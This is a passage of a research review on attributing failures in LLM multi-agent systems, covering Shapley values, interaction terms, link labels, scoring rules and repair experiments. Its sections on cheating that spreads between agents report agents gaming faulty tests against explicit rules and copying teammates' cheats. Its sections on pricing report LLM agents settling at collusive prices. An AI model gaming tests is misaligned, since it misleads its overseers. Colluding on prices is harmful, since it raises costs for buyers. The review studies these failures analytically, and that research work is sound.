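*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These are parts of one agent, not separate agents, but the experiment shows what a complete measurement involves. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B used each combination to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents.

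Some components appear to interact. The figures below are average scores from ten repetitions, all with tools available. Higher is better.

| Components added to tools | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Reflection | 0.193 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.215 |
| Both | 0.220 |

Adding reflection alone lowers the score by 0.040 and adding structured reasoning alone lowers it by 0.018. Adding both lowers it by only 0.013, less than the 0.058 expected if the two effects simply added up. The interaction is 0.220 − 0.193 − 0.215 + 0.233 = 0.045, which is positive because the score measures success and the pair does better than expected. The same calculation on the single initial run gives 0.126, nearly three times as much, so an interaction calculated from one run can be badly misleading.

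Other results from the same study suggest weaker interactions. A model that adds up the five components' separate effects explains 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair makes predictions worse for combinations left out of the fitting, with R² falling from 0.872 to 0.748. The larger model fits noise because it has 16 parameters and only 32 scores, so this result does not rule out interactions, but it suggests that pairwise terms are not always worth including.

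Evidence from teams of agents is more direct but more artificial. The solver and aggregator that jointly caused most failures in Du and Chen's mathematics study would have an interaction term of +1, but the researchers had inserted the solver's error. A similar calculation on Aegis would cover more kinds of team. Its baseline runs supply F(neither) = 0 and its published failures supply F(both) = 1, so each run with two inserted errors would need only two more tests, one with each error alone. These tests would have to reuse the exact errors that Kong and colleagues inserted, because the model that wrote those errors was partly random.

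### The cost of testing pairs, and what removal tests

Calculating exact Shapley values from reruns means testing every combination of errors, so each additional suspected error doubles the number of tests. Limiting the search to pairs is much cheaper:

| Suspected errors | All combinations | No errors, single errors and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion | 562 |

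Random variation further increases the number of runs needed because the interaction term combines four estimates, each with its own error. If each failure rate is close to 50% and comes from m runs, the standard error of I is 1/√m. With five runs per condition, it is 0.45, so chance could easily hide a moderate interaction or create a false one. Reducing it to 0.10 takes 100 runs per condition, or 400 for a single pair. That many runs would be practical only for a few pairs that other evidence already makes suspicious.

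Many Shapley value calculations remove an agent completely instead of correcting its mistake. If the Researcher in the original revenue example reads the wrong column, correcting that error makes the run succeed. Removing the Researcher leaves the Analyst with nothing to convert, so the run still fails. Removal therefore shows whether the team needs the Researcher, but not whether the Researcher's error caused the failure, which is what a developer wants to know.

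*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) adds that removing an agent changes the text all later agents receive. Its method avoids reruns by having a language model read one trace and identify which content supported the final answer. The method then uses this to work out which groups of agents could have supported the answer and calculates a coefficient for each. For a pair, the formula is the same as the interaction term, except that it measures support for the answer instead of failure. Each coefficient is then divided equally among the group's members, so the final scores don't show the relation between them.

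In a test with three agents answering medical questions, this method ranked the agents similarly to a full Shapley calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.814, and used 85.7% fewer model calls. In more complex teams, some agents contributed little to the answer, but disturbing their work could still do great damage. How much an agent contributes to an answer is therefore a poor guide to how far it is to blame for a failure.

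### Does every link lead back to an agent?

A sceptic could reply that blaming a link only postpones the question of whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. In the missing-currency run, a developer who reads "Researcher → Analyst" must still decide which agent's instructions to change. The error types in MAST support this view, since they include withholding information, which is a sender's error, and ignoring input, which is a receiver's.

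*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines exchanges between agents but still attributes failures to the agents themselves. It distinguishes local errors, which are visible in one agent's log, from global errors, which are visible only by comparing the logs of two or more agents. Methods that begin by judging each agent separately did worse on global errors. VerifyMAS instead checks the whole trace for each type of error before identifying the agents responsible. Its output is a set of agents and error types, as in Aegis. This supports examining the exchange during diagnosis, but not necessarily naming it in the label.

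The best reason to attribute a failure to the exchange between two agents is that the repair may belong there. The developer could require a currency field in every message that contains an amount of money, and have the software reject messages without one. This would prevent the failure in the missing-currency run without changing how the Researcher reads reports or how the Analyst converts figures. It would also protect any agent that later joins the team. Similarly, if an agent's request disappears because the software sends it to the wrong place, neither agent on that link has made a mistake.

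*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the related argument that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because interactions can produce failures that no single component shows. It identifies handoffs between agents as one place for checks, along with the agents' instructions and the criteria for accepting the final result.

This reply does not justify a link label for every failure. If the Researcher reads the wrong column, the false number also passes along a link, but a currency field or an acknowledgement would not help. The label is useful when a rule about the exchange would prevent the failure, especially if the same defect appears between other pairs of agents. An experiment could apply repairs chosen from link labels and repairs chosen from single labels, then compare the number of failures on new tasks. Hou and colleagues leave testing repairs guided by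 EDGE to future work because it would require rerunning multi-agent systems at scale.

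## Harms that build up over many exchanges

A rule about messages can prevent a failure when one exchange is defective, as with the missing currency. But when many agents trade, post or set prices, their combined actions can be harmful even if each one is reasonable. The revenue run with five faulty summaries was simpler, because each summary was at least slightly wrong.

### Dividing responsibility for an extreme event

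*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies harms that build up over many exchanges in three simulations where language models make the decisions.

| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Choices | Harm | "Safe" action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, an economy | 10 | 33.8 | Whether to work, how much to spend | Erratic inflation | Work and spend 80% |
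| TwinMarket, a stock market | 10 | 27.2 | Buy, sell or hold ten indices | Erratic prices | Hold |
| SocialNetwork | 20 | 20.6 | Post, like, dislike or ignore | Polarised beliefs | Do nothing |

An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk first passes a threshold chosen by experts. In the social network, the risk is the variance of the agents' beliefs. In the other two simulations, it is a running average of squared surprises:

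Rₜ = 0.94Rₜ₋₁ + 0.06(eₜ₋₁)²

For the economy, e is the change in the inflation rate from one step to the next. Suppose the risk starts at 4, the threshold is 20, and inflation swings by 10 percentage points at every step. The risk then rises to 9.8, 15.2 and 20.3, passing the threshold at the third step. Calming any one of the three swings would have kept the risk below 20 at the third step, so all three pass the decisive-error test, and the earliest-error rule selects the first. But if the swings continue, calming the first only delays the event by one step.

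Tang and colleagues instead divide the risk among all the actions:

1. They replace every action in the run with the safe one.
2. They put the original actions back one at a time in a random order, rerun the simulation after each, and record how much the risk changes.
3. They repeat this for 1,000 random orders and average the changes for each action.

The averages are Shapley values, and they add up to the extra risk compared with a run of only safe actions. A high score does not imply a mistake, since an agent that buys shares for a good reason still scores highly if the market would have been calmer if it had held instead.

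The reruns also replay each original action exactly as recorded, so agents can't react to a changed situation. If one agent's sale made others sell in panic, replacing that sale leaves the panic selling in place, and the method attributes the risk to the agents that panicked.

In the economy, the actions that produced most of the risk came early. Their combined scores passed 90% of the threshold long before the event, with 46% to 79% of the run left, depending on the model. In the social network, the gap between passing 90% and the event was under 2% of the run.

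Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small group of agents typically drives extreme events. They measure this with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. It averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. But random contributions drawn from a bell curve centered on zero would give about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The evidence that a few agents dominate is therefore reasonable for the economy, weak for the market and absent for the social network.

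### Comparison with a Who&When judge

To test the scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the ten highest-scoring actions, 2% to 4% of a typical run, with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. They compared their method with a judge adapted from the Who&When prompts to score every action from 0 to 1 instead of naming one agent and step. The table averages the results over the five models used for the agents.

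| How the ten actions were chosen | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Adapted Who&When judge | 1% | −1% | 7% |
| Testing one action at a time | 14% | 43% | 22% |
| Shapley values | 37% | 60% | 22% |

The judge did no better than chance. But the comparison favours the two methods that rerun the simulation, because they choose actions using the same replacements that the test then applies. The judge had only a table of actions and a description of the risk formula, and its original task was to find one mistake.

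Testing one action at a time is a fairer comparison for Shapley values, because it is the decisive-error test with a graded outcome. It matched Shapley values in the social network but did much worse in the economy and the market, which suggests that combinations of actions matter more there. Shapley scores could also mislead, since replacing the three highest-scoring actions in the economy raised the risk by 32% when Qwen-Plus was the model behind the agents.

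### Cheating that spreads between agents

Harm can also build up because agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring code to a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

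When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so some of this difference may have arisen because cheating was easier on some problems. The experiments that planted a cheat in some agents' records but not in others' are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to copy it.

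Every cheat breaks an explicit rule, so there are too many candidates for a single label. In the team experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. At that rate, a team of 16 starts with about five cheats. If the failure is that cheating spread through the team, correcting one cheat still leaves about four for other agents to copy, so there is no decisive error on the rerun reading. On the idealised reading, the label goes to whichever of the five agents comes first in the log, although all five cheated in the same round.

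The label also leaves out what prompted those first cheats. The team instructions included a true sentence, not written by any agent, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Honest work could also prompt cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

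A single label suits the networks better, because the planted cheater probably started most of the spread. In teams of 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated when the record was empty.

### High prices without a wrong price

Pricing agents provide a case in which no step breaks a rule. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in 42 runs of 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding.

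Prices still settled above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The competitive price was 1.47 for a product that cost 1 to supply, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. With one version of the instructions, the sellers' total profit came close to a monopolist's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with DeepSeek-R1, in which prices were 22% above the competitive level when both agents planned for the long run.

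Buyers pay more, but each agent's price serves its own seller. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant may have "acted in good faith".

Fish and colleagues also reset runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and recorded its next price. Over 3,024 replays, the price rose by an average of 0.039, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Because they measured only the next price, the experiment does not show whether one changed step would alter the prices the market settles at.

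### Can a strict enough standard always find the first departure?

Defenders of the single label can argue that if each step is held to a strict enough standard, there is always a first step that departs from it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes long failed runs as ones where a single early decision introduces the error. Wang and colleagues, who developed DCFA, call the decisive error the most actionable point for repair. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* shows how a stricter standard can be based on each agent's duties, so that a verifier that lets a recoverable mistake through is labeled the failing agent.

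Economists have proposed a strict standard for pricing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, define an audit that each seller must pass separately, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extend it to more kinds of pricing algorithm. The audit estimates a seller's calibrated regret, the average profit it missed by not consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

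regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price charged in period t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, T is the number of periods, and σ is a rule such as "charge 1.57 whenever you charged 1.70".

If both sellers in the market of Fish and colleagues charge 1.70 in every period, each earns 30.4 per period. A seller that had charged 1.57 while the other stayed at 1.70 would have earned 32.1. The difference, about 1.7 per period, is each seller's regret, and both would fail a strict audit. At the competitive price, the regret is zero.

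A strict standard can find fault with each seller, but it does not produce a single label, because both sellers fail equally and every period contributes the same amount. Calling the first period decisive would be arbitrary. The calculation also holds the rival's prices fixed, but a seller trying to maximise long-run profit might reasonably keep its price at 1.70 because it expects the rival to match a cut. To protect buyers, the audit counts this as a fault, even though the agent is following its instructions.

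The verdict also depends on facts outside the record. If the product cost 1.26 to supply instead of 1, 1.70 would be the competitive price and both sellers would pass. Hartline and colleagues found that a seller charging high prices can pass the audit if the auditor accepts too wide a range of possible costs.

The opposing answer is that applying a strict standard means inventing a mistake after the fact. None of the pricing studies discusses failure labels, but several support this view. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that reasonable strategies on both sides can lead to near-monopoly prices, even when one seller ignores the other's prices and so cannot threaten to punish a price cut. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so reaching the same prices without one is legal. *The Computable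 but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) leaves open how to distinguish permissible learning from harmful collusion.

On this view, the label should describe the series of exchanges or a rate over many runs. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each version of the instructions 21 times. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the runs with one version and 29% with the other. A developer can learn from that difference without finding a wrong price in any run.

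### Which repairs each answer predicts

Correcting the first departure should prevent most of the harm if that departure caused it, but should do little if the harm comes from the pattern of exchanges. In that case, changing the conditions under which the agents interact should work better.

Vaid's results support each prediction in different circumstances. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, so preventing that cheat would avoid most of the copying. The same addition raised gpt-5.6-luna's rate from 44% to 96%, so many agents would have cheated anyway. When the record contained several cheats, correcting one would hardly have helped, since the rate was 100% with three cheats and still 96% with one.

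Timing also matters. Once other agents had seen a cheat, marking it as wrong was only a partial repair:

- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.
- After an honest agent's warning, 20% cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had.

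Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This changes the rule for the whole team, as recommended in the second answer, but it works by preventing the first cheat from being accepted.

For pricing, Garra compared three changes, using the version of the instructions that had led to higher prices. Each row of the table covers seven runs, and the runs without a change come from the original 21.

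| Change | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.473 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 1.473 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty deducted from profits | 1.508 | 1.473 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Changing the payoffs or the market worked better than warning the agents, although each change was tested in only seven runs. But instructions can matter as much as market conditions. The other version of the instructions, which mentions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, lowered the average price to 1.398 without any of these changes. With GPT-4, Fish and colleagues found that this version still left prices above the competitive level.

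In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) add that checking prompts and models is not enough. Agents that set a price every period from the full price history could keep prices high when they faced each other. Agents that worked from summaries and only periodically updated a range of possible prices moved towards competitive pricing.

Changing only one agent can also reduce the harm. When Keppo and colleagues made one of the two sellers short-sighted, the price increase fell from 22% to 10%. Giving one seller less data lowered it to 7%. The original sellers were identical, so a developer could have changed either one, and the results don't support blaming an individual agent. The repair worked because the high prices depended on both sellers, as in joint causation, and not because one of them had departed from a standard first.

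Changing the conditions is not always better either, so a developer who blames the pattern still has to test which change breaks it. With three long-sighted sellers, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level, and the increase fell to 3% only with five.

No study here has directly compared the two kinds of repair. Researchers could do so with the replay method of Fish and colleagues by correcting the first price that fails a strict standard, letting the agents continue to period 300, and comparing the final prices with those from runs under changed conditions.

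## How common shared causes are, and what richer labels cost and gain

A developer could reasonably keep the single label if failures with several causes are rare, or if a fuller label takes more work than it saves. Published estimates of the share of failures with several causes seem to range from a minority to nearly all, but the researchers counted different things.

### Three figures that measure different things

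| Figure | Failures examined | What researchers counted | What it suggests if taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.7% (555 of 1,299) | Single agents on four benchmarks | Failures that editing one step repaired | One correction is often enough |
| 48% (14 of 29) | Magentic-One logs from Who&When | Labels that reviewers doubted | About half of single labels are unsafe |
| 95% (138 of 145) | A team solving maths problems, with one inserted fault | Failures that needed both a solver's error and the aggregator's | Almost every failure has two causes |

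The first figure, from Bonagiri and colleagues, depends on how many repairs their method, CausalFlow, could find. A fourth correction per step might have repaired more runs. However, a model predicted most outcomes, and applying the manual audit's error rates to the two web benchmarks lowers the total to about 41%. The other 57% of failures did not necessarily have several causes. On SealQA Hard, for example, many agents failed because they never retrieved the information they needed, and rewriting one step could not supply it.

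A failure can have more than one cause even if a single correction repairs it. Du and Chen found 138 failures in which correcting either the solver or the aggregator would have been enough, so Bonagiri and colleagues' test should count all 138 as repairable with one edit. "One correction is enough in 95% of cases" and "two agents share the cause in 95% of cases" could therefore both be true of the same failures.

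The 48% figure, from the label review by Ma and colleagues, mixes shared causes with possible labelling mistakes. Their reasons for doubt overlapped, so the number of logs with several attempts or a coordination problem could be anywhere from nine to 14 of the 29. In any other doubtful logs, the only reason for doubt was that the labelled step contained no clear error, which may just mean that the label was wrong. With only 29 logs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of doubtful labels is 31% to 66%, and all of the logs come from one system.

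Du and Chen's figure reflects the aggregator's declared duty, and teams without such a safeguard could have far fewer joint causes.

None of the three figures measures overdetermination. The closest estimate comes from the VERSE experiments, where the model fixed a quarter of the repaired runs only by making more than one edit, but nobody checked that each edit was necessary.

Researchers could measure all of these structures on one random sample of natural failures. For each failure, they would correct each suspected mistake alone and then in pairs. About 385 failures would be enough to estimate the share with each structure to within five percentage points. With four suspected steps per failure and three reruns per test, this would take 11,550 runs. The tests would miss repairs outside the four steps, but they would separate failures with one decisive error from those with several or none.

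### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two.

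*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) compares the NASA results with those for other kinds of software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| Two or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| Three or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
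| Four or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. The percentages for medical devices may be too high, because only 109 of 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions, and complex failures may be harder to document.

Between 32% and 83% of these failures needed a combination of conditions, but such a failure can come from a single mistake. In an example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Both conditions are legitimate inputs, and the only mistake is in the code that handles them, so a developer would fix the program in one place.

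The closest parallel is joint causation, because removing any one condition prevents the failure. In the revenue run with the missing currency, the conditions would include two errors, the Researcher's omission and the Analyst's assumption, and the ordinary fact that the company reports in dollars. The counts also give no information about overdetermination, since they cover what triggers one fault, not what happens when two faults occur in the same run.

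The numbers may be higher for agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of inputs may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a trace is such a sequence. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that "Mandelbugs", which are complex, hard-to-locate bugs, tend to need more interacting factors than other bugs.

The most transferable idea is a search strategy. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a project page from the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors generally cause most failures and that larger combinations are progressively rarer. If agent failures follow the same pattern, testing single corrections and then pairs would be sensible when resources are limited. The search would be incomplete, since pairs missed 3% to 38% of the failures in the table.

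### Programs with several faults

Research on fault localisation, which tries to find the faulty lines in a program, is a closer match. One common approach compares which lines run in passing and failing tests. The Ochiai formula, for example, scores each line by

score = f / √(F × (f + p)),

where f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests.

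Suppose a program has 20 failing tests. If one faulty line causes them all and no passing test runs it, the line scores 20/√(20 × 20) = 1. If two faulty lines cause ten failures each, both score 10/√(20 × 10) = 0.71. A harmless line that runs in all 20 failing tests and 15 passing ones scores 0.76, so it now ranks above both faults.

The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports such interference in 67% of programs in one set of experiments and 80% in another, by DiGiuseppe and Jones. But they also found that several faults made methods only about 2% less effective at finding the first one. The remaining faults became harder to find as the number of faults grew, and some could not be located at all.

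This is good evidence for using a single label repeatedly. Developers can fix the first fault, run the tests again and look for the next. *FPA-FL* (2017) calls this the "one-fault-at-a-time" approach and notes that developers know how many tests are failing but not how many faults are responsible. Its score measures only the first round, so a method can score well even if the second fault is much harder to find.

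The approach also works better for programs than for agents. A program's remaining faults stay in the code, and good tests keep failing until the developer fixes those faults. An agent team may succeed on the next run by luck, or because correcting one of two joint causes was enough. Fault localisation also compares many runs of the same program, whereas most failure attribution methods use only one trace.

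The share of failures with "one cause" depends on whether researchers count conditions, statements, agent steps or whole programs. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) cites a study by Böhme and Roychoudhury in which a single statement caused only about 10% of failures, which seems to contradict the counts of trigger conditions. But a statement is a smaller unit than a mistake. If a programmer forgets to handle empty files, repairing that one mistake may take changes to five statements.

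Software researchers also have to choose which answer counts as correct. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) notes that benchmarks usually take the "faulty lines" from one corrected version of the program, although other fixes may exist. A method that identifies a different workable fix can then score lower, much as a method can score lower on an agent benchmark for preferring another valid plan.

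### What fuller labels cost

The Who&When annotators spent about 27 minutes per log. For MP-Bench, In and colleagues spent about 346 hours on 289 logs, or 72 minutes per log. But three experts read each MP-Bench log, so each reading took about 24 minutes.

MP-Bench's logs differ in length from Who&When's, so annotation times have to be compared per step. At MP-Bench's pace per step, one expert would need about 79 hours for the Who&When logs, close to the 84 hours its original annotators spent. Judging every step, explaining each error and proposing a better action therefore seems to take one reader about as long as agreeing on a single label. Most of the extra time comes from the second and third readers.

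That is still a substantial amount of time. At the Who&When pace, annotators could label about 755 logs once each in 346 hours. A benchmark's creators could reasonably prefer the larger dataset for training a model and three readings of each log for studying disagreement. When diagnosing individual failures, the two extra readings would add about 48 minutes per failure. If they helped in a quarter of failures, they would have to save more than three hours in each of those to make up for the time spent.

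Extra readers cannot establish how errors combine, because that takes reruns, which can be cheap. Bonagiri and colleagues spent $84.69 on model calls for their four main experiments, or about 15 cents per working repair, but their traces were short and a model predicted many of the outcomes.

Preparing a system for reruns can cost more than the reruns themselves:

- Ma and colleagues found that adding the ability to save and restore states took considerable engineering work.
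- For exact replay, Du and Chen run one test at a time on an otherwise idle server, because running several together can slightly change a model's calculations.
- Bonagiri and colleagues required agents to record each step in a fixed structure. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, their agent solved 75.0% this way, compared with 88.1% for a model that answered freely. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, so they only recovered the loss.

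The structured agent did better than free answering on two of the other three benchmarks, so the format does not always lower accuracy.

### How a method could game each scoring rule

A richer label also needs a scoring rule that rewards a good diagnosis. In an invented log of eight steps, three experts marked step 2, two marked step 5 and one marked step 7. The table compares a cautious method that names only step 2 with a useless one that lists all eight steps in order. In the last row, the three marked steps are treated as equally responsible, and the useless method divides responsibility equally among all eight.

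| Scoring rule | Names only step 2 | Lists every step |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, the share of marked steps found | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| F1, which also penalises false alarms | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ranked list, scored by nDCG | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Distance between responsibility profiles (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The useless method does at least as well on every rule. Limiting the ranked list to its first five steps helps a little, lowering the useless method's score to 0.56. Listing every step works mainly on short logs. In a log of 130 steps with three errors, it would give an F1 of only 0.05, but about two-thirds of the logs in Who&When have ten entries or fewer.

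Exact match prevents this kind of hedging by allowing only one answer, although a method can still guess the label's usual position. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* also allows a margin around the labelled step, which is easier to exploit. With a margin of five steps, a method that always names the middle step is correct on every log with up to ten entries.

The same tension appears in Hou and colleagues' tests on MAST. Their method, EDGE, raised Mistral-Small's recall, the share of true error types it found, from 31.5% to 34.6%. Precision, the share of reported errors that were real, fell from 29.9% to 28.6%. F1 rose slightly, even though accuracy over all the yes-or-no decisions fell from 62.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by reporting few errors when most error types are absent. Without EDGE, Gemma 3 found only 5.8% of the errors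 but had an accuracy of 69.1%.

A method can also score well on responsibility profiles by using knowledge of the team instead of the failure. In Du and Chen's mathematics team, a method could always assign half of the responsibility to the aggregator and a sixth to each of the three solvers, without reading the trace. Its error would be 0.33 when the aggregator and one solver were equally responsible. The model judge's average error was 0.589 over the whole study, and Audita's was 0.170 when it was given the correct answers.

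Benchmarks could discourage hedging by publishing the scores of hedging strategies alongside those of real methods. A stronger safeguard for repair sets is to apply all the proposed corrections and check that the run succeeds, then leave out each correction in turn and check that the run fails again. A list of every step would fail the second check because most of its corrections would be unnecessary.

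### Two failures labelled in every format

In the overdetermined revenue run, the Researcher uses the wrong year and the Analyst uses the wrong exchange rate. In the accumulating run, five agents each lower the figure by 1.5% as they summarise it, and the user accepts an error of up to 5%.

| Format | Overdetermined run | Accumulating run |
|---|---|---|
| Single label, if later agents keep their mistakes | No single cause | No single cause |
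| Single label, if later agents then act correctly | Researcher, step 1 | First summary |
| Ranked list | Researcher and Analyst, ordered by experts' marks | Five tied summaries, or an empty list |
| List of errors | Wrong year; wrong exchange rate | Five inaccurate summaries |
| Minimal repair sets | {Researcher, Analyst} | Any two of the five summaries |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1/2 for each summary |
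| Link between agents | Researcher → Analyst: wrong year; the rate has no link | Every handoff from a summary: figure altered |
| Interaction between two errors | −1 | −1 for every pair |

The ranked list could be empty for the accumulating run because each summary, judged separately, is well within the user's margin, so an expert could reasonably mark all five as correct. The interaction between two errors in that run is calculated with the other three left in place. Any four errors cause the failure but three do not, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

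Different formats suit the two failures. For the overdetermined run, the repair set is the most useful label because it shows that both agents need correcting. For the accumulating run, the ten possible pairs are accurate but awkward. The link label points to a simpler repair, which is to require every summary to copy figures unchanged. Degrees of responsibility are easy to misread as shares of blame, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that degrees below 1 are sometimes considered inappropriate in tort law.

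A "no single cause" label would be easy to add to existing benchmarks, and with it the Who&When annotators would not have had to choose an agent every time. The label is correct for both runs on the stricter reading, but alone it gives the developer little help. A method could also overuse it. If 30% of the failures in a benchmark had no single cause, a method that always gave this answer would score 30%. Benchmarks should therefore require a repair set or a link along with the label.

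Models may also fail to answer that no agent caused a failure, even when a benchmark allows that answer. The judges did this in Du and Chen's simulated accidents that no agent had caused.

### Do fuller labels lead to more repairs?

A richer label is worth the extra effort only if it helps someone repair more failures. MP-Bench measures agreement with experts rather than repairs, and Hou and colleagues leave repairs guided by EDGE to future work. The closest evidence comes from Bonagiri and colleagues, who compared editing one step with two ways of revising a whole answer. In Self-Refine, a model can criticise and rewrite its answer several times. In Self-Reflection, the model is told that its answer was wrong, analyses the error and tries again once.

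| Benchmark | CausalFlow, one step edited | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Editing one step repaired a larger share of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but on MBPP, rewriting the whole program with Self-Refine repaired nearly twice as large a share. A rewrite can correct several bugs at once, so some of those programs may have needed more than one change. It may also be easier for a model to rewrite a short program than to find its fault, in which case the developer needs no label.

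The comparison has several problems. CausalFlow's prompts included the correct answer, and it could try three corrections at every step. Each method also started from its own set of failures, and CausalFlow's may have been easier, since on GSM8K it had 330 to repair and the other two had fewer than 175. Most importantly, none of the methods gave the model a list of several causes or a faulty link.

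A decisive experiment would vary only the label:

1. Researchers collect natural failures from several agent teams and use reruns to find out which corrections work, alone and in pairs. They then sort the failures into those with one decisive error, joint causes, overdetermination, accumulation and omissions.
2. They randomly assign each failure to one of five conditions: no diagnosis, one correct step, a list of all the causes, the same list with a note on whether to fix one or all of them, or a faulty link. All the labels are accurate and similar in length, so the experiment compares formats and not the skill of the method that produced them.
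3. Developers and coding agents repair the system with equal time and budgets. They can change instructions, tools or the rules for messages, but they cannot insert the correct answer.
4. Researchers rerun the original task many times, then test the repaired system on new tasks. They record both the failures that remain and any new ones that the repair caused.
5. Each repairer whose system still fails receives a new diagnosis in the same format and tries again. This tests whether a single label catches up after two or three rounds.

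If critics of the single label are right, fuller labels should help most with overdetermined failures in the first round of repair. When errors jointly cause a failure, repairs based on either kind of label should fix the original task, but systems repaired from a single label should fail more often on new tasks that expose the remaining error. If defenders of the single label are right, these differences should be small or disappear after another round.

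Sorting failures in the first stage matters because rare benefits are easy to miss. Suppose a fuller label raises the repair rate for overdetermined failures from 50% to 65%. An experiment would need about 170 such failures per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only a quarter of the failures in an unsorted sample were overdetermined and the label made no difference to the rest, the overall gain would be under four percentage points, and the experiment would need about 2,800 failures per condition.
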